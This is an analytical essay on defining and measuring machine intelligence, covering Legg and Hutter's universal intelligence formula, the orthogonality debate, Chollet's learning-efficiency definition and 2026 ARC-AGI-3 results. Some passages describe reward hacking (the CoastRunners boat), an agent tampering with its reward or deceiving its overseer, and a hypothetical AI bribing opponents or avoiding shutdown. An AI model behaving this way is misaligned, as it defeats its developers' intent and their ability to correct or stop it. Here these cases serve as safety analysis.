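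C is still a risk even though it fails on few prompts, because anyone who discovers one of them can use it every time and share it with others. The developer can also reproduce the failure, which makes it easier to fix than one of D's, which may not recur for another hundred attempts. Testers therefore need to report the harm rate for repeated attempts as well as single ones, and to choose the number of attempts, k, based on how many times a determined attacker could try.

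## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The definitions so far are based on what a system produces in reply to a prompt. Intelligence can also be defined by how well a system achieves goals when its actions have consequences, including in unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter distilled the definitions they had collected into one of their own, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a robot or a person.

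They wanted a measure that would suit any machine, because tests made for people can mislead when a machine takes them. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that did about as well as a person on IQ tests.

### The formula, term by term

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition into an equation. The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a more capable agent would also keep track of the results in case the coins are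 biased.

The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. This can represent many different goals, because the environment determines what earns a reward, which could be winning at chess or writing a good novel. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

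K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The program runs on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

over all such environments that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

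Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. It excels in only one environment, which has a small weight, and does badly in nearly every other. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. Planning raises the score further. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

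AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in and has to guess from what it has seen. Intelligence tests already reward guessing the simplest pattern. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. When simple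 environments count for more, an agent that assumes simple patterns will do well on average.

An intelligent agent can still be unlucky in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger points to one banknote after another and hands it over whenever the player says yes. An intelligent player learns to say yes and does so at the 13th note, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who accepts that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure averages over many environments so that such luck doesn't decide the score.

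Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is complex, but it is very easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the situations people care about are rarely simple. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10<sup>−301</sup>, and a hospital ward would take far more bits. Two agents that differed only in how well they ran hospitals would have practically identical scores. Legg and Hutter could answer that a very high score requires an agent to learn well in general, and that such an agent would probably learn to run a hospital too. That prediction would need to be tested.

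### Two agents, two environments

To see how much the weights matter, suppose there are only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, and two agents with the following expected rewards.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second | 10 bits | about 0.001 | 0 | 1.0 |

A scores 0.9 × 0.125, or 0.1125. B scores 0.8 × 0.125 plus about 0.001, or roughly 0.101. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, even though it fails completely in the second environment and B does nearly as well in the first.

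If a different reference machine swaps the two complexities, so that the first environment takes 10 bits and the second takes 3, A's score drops to about 0.0009 and B's rises to about 0.126, more than 140 times A's, although neither agent has changed. B would also overtake A if the first environment's program stayed at 3 bits and the second's were 6 bits or shorter.

### A quantity nobody can compute

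Using the formula requires knowing K for each environment, which is impossible in general, as it was for Choi's formula. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time with no way to tell whether they will ever stop. By Bridgman's standard, universal intelligence isn't an operational definition, because nobody can carry out the operation.

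Legg and Hutter accept that their formula is not a practical test and argue that a definition doesn't have to be one. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has none. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define the concept well and keep improving the tests. This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's separation of a construct from the tests that measure it.

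### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a harder problem. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine can alter K only by a limited amount, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translating program. If that program is c bits long, no environment's complexity rises by more than c bits. But the weights are powers of two, so even a limited change in K can change them greatly. Seven bits were enough to reverse the result in the example, and a translating program of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

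Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, when built for one reference machine, begins with a particular action. One possible environment gives no reward forever to an agent that begins with that action, and full reward forever to an agent that begins with any other. Some other reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and every agent that begins differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

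The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and that an examiner should choose a simple, natural one. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they found that natural choices did not much affect the ranking of their simple example agents. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural", though. A 2010 proposal weighted machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but provably no stable set of weights exists. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines that short programs can translate to and from a standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard.

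This objection doesn't affect a comparison in which one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment, because no choice of weights would put that agent behind. Few pairs of real systems are like this, so most comparisons depend partly on a decision about which environments matter.

Leike and Hutter show that an agent like Block's lookup machine can come very close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table, provided that later rewards count for little. Legg and Hutter had already accepted such a machine as intelligent, saying they "simply do not care" how it works inside. Their position is consistent, but anyone persuaded by Block's argument will reject it.

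### Turning the formula into a test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical version, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Software generates random BF programs to serve as environments, and an agent's score is its average reward across them. A program one bit longer is half as likely to be generated, so sampling weights the environments without anyone having to calculate K. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since it may never stop. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

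They tested six agents. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were an agent that acted at random, one that tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. The ranking depended on the number of turns. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because it builds a more complex model of its surroundings and learns more slowly.

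The results changed little when Legg and Veness altered the number of symbols the machine could store in each cell or the order in which it reported observations and rewards. But these are all small variations on one machine, and they say they have a single data point as evidence that a natural machine gives sensible results. The test also relies heavily on very simple environments, since almost 40% of the usable random programs had ten symbols or fewer.

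In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a different kind of test, an "anytime" test that an examiner can stop at any moment to get an estimate of the subject's intelligence. The estimate improves the longer the test runs. They intended the test for any subject, including animals and extraterrestrials. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later tested a prototype with environments of only three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that people did no better on it than a simple Q-learning program, and suspect that the environments contained simple random patterns that suit algorithms better than people. A strict operationalist would have to conclude that the program was as intelligent as the people who took the test. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the result is a reason to doubt the prototype.

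Suites of games are a more familiar approximation. A suite that averages the scores on 57 games gives each a weight of 1/57 and every other environment a weight of zero. This removes the reference machine, but the examiner decides which environments count by choosing the games. Legg and Hutter made this criticism of an earlier proposal, the Turing Ratio, which would rate programs on a broad range of tasks and games but leaves open which ones to use and how much each should count. Some suites generate new levels automatically so that an agent can't memorise them. The generator then plays the same role as the reference machine, because it determines which environments are common.

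How general a program looks on a game suite also depends on what counts as the agent. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari suite, but it trained separately on each game. Each trained copy was therefore a specialist, like Deep Blue, even though the learning method succeeded across the whole suite. The amount of training also matters. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that a developer can raise a program's skill by training it on more data.

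### Reward, however the agent gets it

The formula counts reward regardless of how the agent obtained it, which is its most important omission for safety. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

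If points are the reward, V is higher for the circling boat than for a boat that wins the race, so the circling program counts as more intelligent. This is partly reasonable, because finding a loophole takes ability, and that ability matters to anyone worried about misuse. But the developer wanted a program that races, and the definition has no second function to score how well the program achieved that intended outcome.

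Legg and Hutter recognised an extreme form of the problem. They wrote that the framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They compared this to a person taking drugs. They said a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they treated this system as part of the environment. This solves the problem in theory, but in practice the goal system is software or a person, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with the software or deceive the person.

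The definition also doesn't limit which goals an agent pursues. The sum includes environments that reward helping people and environments that reward harming them. Suppose a developer trains an agent never to deceive anyone. The agent will then do worse in environments that reward deception. If it was already choosing its actions perfectly, the restriction could not raise its overall score. Under this measure, almost any firm restriction on behaviour, however sensible, would appear to carry an alignment tax.

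Caution can also reduce the score. An agent can correct mistaken initial assumptions by exploring, and Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp that explores enough to eventually do well in every environment, in a weak sense. To do so, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar idea central to the debate about AI risk with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal (a goal that it pursues for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His best-known example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth, including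 its people, into them.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction, depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

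In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is presumably one of those. In the second premise, the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They think both premises are true when read this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

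Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning throughout doesn't help. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and a mind that far exceeds ours should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a program that considers only moves on a board isn't dangerous. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could consider all this wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worth the harm. They still accept that powerful instrumental systems could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly.

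Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on its goal, but its only standard for judging the alternatives would be the number of paperclips. Switching to protecting ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would decide not to. It could also understand the claim that killing everyone is wrong without caring about it.

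A reader makes the same point in the *LessWrong* discussion of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, observing that the orthogonality thesis allows an agent to consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Another offers a version of AIXI as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and its goal would never change. Müller and Cannon answer that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but their objection to the first premise still fails. An agent that did well across nearly all environments would have to find bribes and avoid being turned off wherever doing so increased its reward, and the formula doesn't require it to question the reward. Universal intelligence therefore seems to be a single notion that is both general and instrumental, which Müller and Cannon say the argument lacks.

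Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes stable final goals like making paperclips are possible. He doubts that all three claims hold, but says the possibility that they do lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they did hold, people might not be safe, since the true morality could favour replacing them with happier beings.

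Some goals are unstable for a more practical reason. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-making AI adopts a new goal, and promises to preserve an enormous number of them if it agrees. The paperclip maker would get more paperclips by giving up its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that nearly any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version is that for nearly any such pair of goal and intelligence level, there is some environment where they are compatible. The threat is a counterexample only to the strong version.

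Even the strong thesis wouldn't show that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then using it as a claim about what is probable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but a tiger's intelligence also comes with values, so it doesn't follow that an AI's values would be good for people.

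Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, note that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour in practice, and cite evidence that more capable models now tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that it does not hold for a capable model that never had such training or whose users have removed it. They also found, in nine studies with 3,895 participants, that people tended to infer an AI's moral qualities from its intelligence. In two of the pilot studies, participants who read that an AI had suddenly become more intelligent then rated it as more moral, although they were not told that its values had changed.

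## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence credits an agent for the rewards it earns, whether it learned how to earn them or had that skill built in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a definition of intelligence should capture this difference. His operational definition is skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. By this definition, a child who plays passable chess after ten games may be more intelligent than a program that beats the world champion.

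### Why skill is not enough

The argument has five steps:

1. A developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of that task.
2. A developer can also raise it by supplying more training data for the task.
3. Neither method has to make the system any better at dealing with something new.
4. Intelligence is the ability to deal with new things, so skill at a known task doesn't demonstrate it.
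5. A measure of intelligence must therefore compare the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience that went into it.

Chollet calls the first two methods "buying" skill. Deep Blue's engineers did this by building in knowledge of chess. To show how data can do the same, Chollet describes a program that records many moments from a video game, each with a good action. At each new moment, the program copies the action from the most similar recorded one. With enough recordings, it could reach any level of skill at that game, but it would be useless at any other game.

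OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below championship level had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet argues that playing chess well is a sign of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have reached the same skill by another route, so the fact that people judge one another's intelligence by chess need not count against the fourth step.

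The third step is harder to defend for today's language models. Their developers train them on text on almost every subject, and that breadth might itself make them better at new tasks. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that methods derived from deep learning might eventually generalise strongly, but argued that beating people at another game could not prove it.

### The formula in simplified form

Chollet turns the definition into an equation. With some of the notation stripped out, the intelligence of a system is

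$$I = \operatorname*{average}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ v_T \cdot \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks T that the examiner cares about and that the system can learn to do well enough. The value v<sub>T</sub> is what the examiner thinks that level of skill is worth. The other three terms are generalization difficulty (G), priors (P) and experience (E), and Chollet expresses each as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

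Priors are the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a great deal about cookery adds almost nothing to a system's priors in a test of chess. Experience is the relevant information the system receives in training that it has not already absorbed. If a fast learner needs ten lessons and a slow one needs 100, Chollet counts ten lessons of experience for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one, even if both sit through all 100.

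Generalization difficulty is high when the behaviour that worked in training won't work in the test. Suppose a program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed. Chollet concludes that preparing for unknown situations takes more than the simplest explanation of past data, which conflicts with the Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's formula.

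For a worked example, suppose the shortest adequate program for some task is 1,000 bits long and success is worth 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 500 bits, or 0.5 |
| Experience (E) | 300 bits, or 0.3 | 500 bits, or 0.5 |
| Generalization difficulty (G) | 600 bits, or 0.6 | 300 bits, or 0.3 |
| Score, G/(P + E) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Both systems end up equally skilled, but A is five times as intelligent. A system that started with the complete solution would have no generalization left to do, so it would score zero however well it performed. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through, and gives no credit for those that leave it short of the required skill.)

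Everything a system knows before measurement begins counts as a prior, so, oddly, an experienced surgeon would score worse at learning an operation than a student who learned it equally quickly but knew nothing about it beforehand. This suits Chollet's purpose, which is to measure learning efficiency, but it wouldn't help a patient choose a surgeon, because it doesn't measure existing skill.

Chollet acknowledges that the choice of scope is also subjective. He points to a theorem that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so any useful measure has to favour some problems. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, while Chollet favours tasks that matter to people. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's can't be computed exactly, so a test has to approximate it.

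### From grids to games

Chollet's approximation is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It is meant to equalise priors instead of measuring them. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: that the world contains objects, that some of them pursue goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that things have shapes and positions. The puzzles exclude words, arrows and other learned symbols.

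Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first pair starts with a red shape of six squares, a blue one of four and a green one of two, and only the red shape remains in the second grid. The solver might guess that the rule is "keep the red shape" or "keep the largest shape". In the next pair, the red shape has two squares, the blue one five and the green one three, and only the blue shape remains, which rules out "keep the red shape". The test grid has a yellow shape of seven squares and smaller ones in red and blue. The answer is to keep the yellow shape, but yellow has not appeared before, so a program that had only memorised which colour was kept in each pair would fail.

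The score is ordinary accuracy, the share of puzzles solved. The argument that it measures learning rests on the benchmark's design, which gives the solver only a few examples of each rule and keeps the test puzzles secret.

For years the design seemed to work. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34%. Language models on their own did much worse, scoring 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called it a surprising and important advance and accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

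ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the puzzles harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of them, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, released the third version in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games without instructions. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to discover what the squares represent, what the actions do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

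The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that finishes in 20 gets full credit and one that takes 40 gets less. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. An average person would score well below 100%, because many people need more actions than the median or give up on a level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

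### What the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier grid puzzles did, because each action is a unit of experience, but it still covers only part of the formula.

| Term in the formula | How ARC-AGI-3 handles it |
|---|---|
| Skill | Counts the levels completed |
| Experience during the test | Counts actions |
| Experience before the test | Not measured |
| Priors | Limits what the games require, but doesn't measure what the system knows |
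| Generalization difficulty | Keeps some games hidden, but doesn't calculate a value |

The largest gap between the formula and the benchmark scores is in how they treat training data. A language model may have read thousands of descriptions of maze games, and its score isn't adjusted for that. Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but the formula would count that practice against o3, and the published score doesn't. ARC Prize argues that players can't memorise the games because some stay hidden. Hiding games protects against leaked answers, but a system can still have had a great deal of practice at games of the same kind.

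An action is also an imperfect unit of experience, since a player may learn the goal of the game from one move and nothing from the next. The score doesn't count thinking between moves, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost beside it, though Chollet's paper treats efficient computation and efficient use of information as separate.

### The scores of 2026

The first results suggested that AI models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%. All three scores are from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games.

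OpenAI suspected that the official harness was lowering Sol's score, and tested this by changing two settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced it with a summary, a step called compaction. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

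Other developers built more elaborate harnesses. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99% on the public games with two of Anthropic's models. Part of that score came from having the second model play any game on which the first scored below 80, and keeping the better result.

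In August, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% on the same games. Its agent, AVO, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose baseline score was 30%. AVO added a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up software for its chips. To adapt it to the games, the company changed only the tools and the scoring.

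ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% with the provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's own system to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long records. ARC Prize tested both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

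| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra thinking than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness. The adapter also made Astra cost less to run at every effort setting, presumably because its earlier conclusions were kept and it didn't have to work them out again. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

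In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's successor, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though this again depended on the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the model's standard score as 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

Faisal also reports the results of the year's competition, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. Entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware and publish how the systems work. Four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the grand prize.

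A much lower score from the same competition may matter more for Chollet's definition. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Its developers trained it from scratch, so it can't have started with much general knowledge. If its denominator is small enough, the formula could rate it as more intelligent than systems that scored twice as high, but nobody has calculated the denominators.

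### The model or the whole system

The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, so it matters whose intelligence the test is supposed to measure. Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness, not the model. ARC Prize keeps its harness minimal to test every company's model under the same conditions, and because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games without a more elaborate one.

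Chollet's paper argues that if an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that prints it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Similarly, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, and test that program before acting, contains somebody's good idea about how to learn, so some of the credit for a score of 99% belongs to the people who had the idea.

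But a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and that would not be a fair test of their intelligence. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in its products. Chollet's formal definition supports this argument, because it describes an intelligent system as including an internal state and a rule for updating that state after each step. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a game, so anything it learns has to go into its context or into files, and deleting its reasoning removes part of the system that learns.

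*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agents test guesses about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files they can read later. Without these files, they would lose most of what they had learned whenever their context filled up. The model's weights are not updated by training on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard.

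The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet has since ruled out harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to every customer. This seems right. A memory that stores the model's own thoughts gives it no information about the games, so 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra learns in normal use. Advice on how to play is a prior, which the formula would count against the system. AVO is a borderline case, because the agent was general but its tools for the games were not. NVIDIA also used the public games, which developers can study in advance.

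The standard score still measures only how well a model learns when it has to write down everything it will need. This requirement can greatly change how models compare. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness (70.3% to 49.8%), but by only 2.5 points when each company's adapter preserves its model's reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. However, it can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, which makes it harder to check how the model reached its answer.

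### A target that keeps moving

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees and calls the result meaningful progress, but doesn't consider Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. Marcus, who has long been sceptical of language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He thinks the key unknown is how robust that ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

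ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether a system can create new ideas and is due in early 2027. Another new test invites the old complaint that the standard for intelligence keeps moving. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics would say "that's not thinking". Chollet replied in 2019 that this complaint confuses a process with its product. The researchers who built a chess program showed intelligence, and the program is what their intelligence produced. On this view, the target was always the ability to learn, and critics were right to reject chess as evidence of it.

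That answer worked better for chess than it does for ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's own foundation, ARC Prize, designed to measure learning. ARC Prize did say at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent the excuse afterwards. It also made a testable prediction that AI systems would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. That prediction failed when Astra needed fewer.

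The complaint is stronger against the series as a whole. ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it builds each new test around what current systems can't do. A low score on a new version therefore partly reflects how its designers chose the tasks, as with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It shows that a gap exists but gives little indication of its size. A test of invention also measures something different from a test of how quickly a player learns a game's rules, so a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would not overturn what the earlier scores established about learning.

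### The cost of mistakes

The definition's main omission from a safety perspective is the harm a system does while it learns. Suppose two systems learn the right dose of a sedative by treating patients. One tries large doses, finds the answer after 10 patients and seriously harms two of them. The other starts low, needs 40 patients and harms nobody. A score like ARC-AGI-3's, which counts actions, would favour the first. Chollet's formula counts information instead of trials, so it might rate the two equally, but it would not count the injuries either.

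Chollet mentions the problem. The paper lists "risk efficiency" among several extra terms that a designer could add, for cases where gathering experience is dangerous. It also suggests that efficient use of information often reduces risk anyway, presumably because a system that needs fewer trials has fewer chances to do damage. But it concedes that seeking out novelty can speed up learning and be more dangerous. A designer could add a penalty for harm to the denominator:

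$$\frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T + \lambda R_T}$$

Here R<sub>T</sub> is the harm done during training and λ is its weight. The reckless system can score higher when λ is zero, but the careful one does once λ is large enough. Someone has to choose λ, as with the penalties for wrong answers in medicine.

### Skills a system doesn't have yet

If intelligence is the rate at which a system gains skills, a test of its present skills can badly understate what it will soon be able to do. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on breaking into a water plant's control system, and each succeeds in 5% of attempts. One learns slowly and would still be near 5% after a week of practice, while the other could reach 80% after a day with the manual and a copy of the software. The test gives both models the same score, although the second is far more dangerous.

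Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when run inside AVO, with no change to the model. An evaluator who had tested it only with a basic harness would have underestimated what a determined user could get from it. When testing for dangerous skills, evaluators therefore need to give a model documents, practice and a working memory, and measure how its success rate rises with each hour of use.

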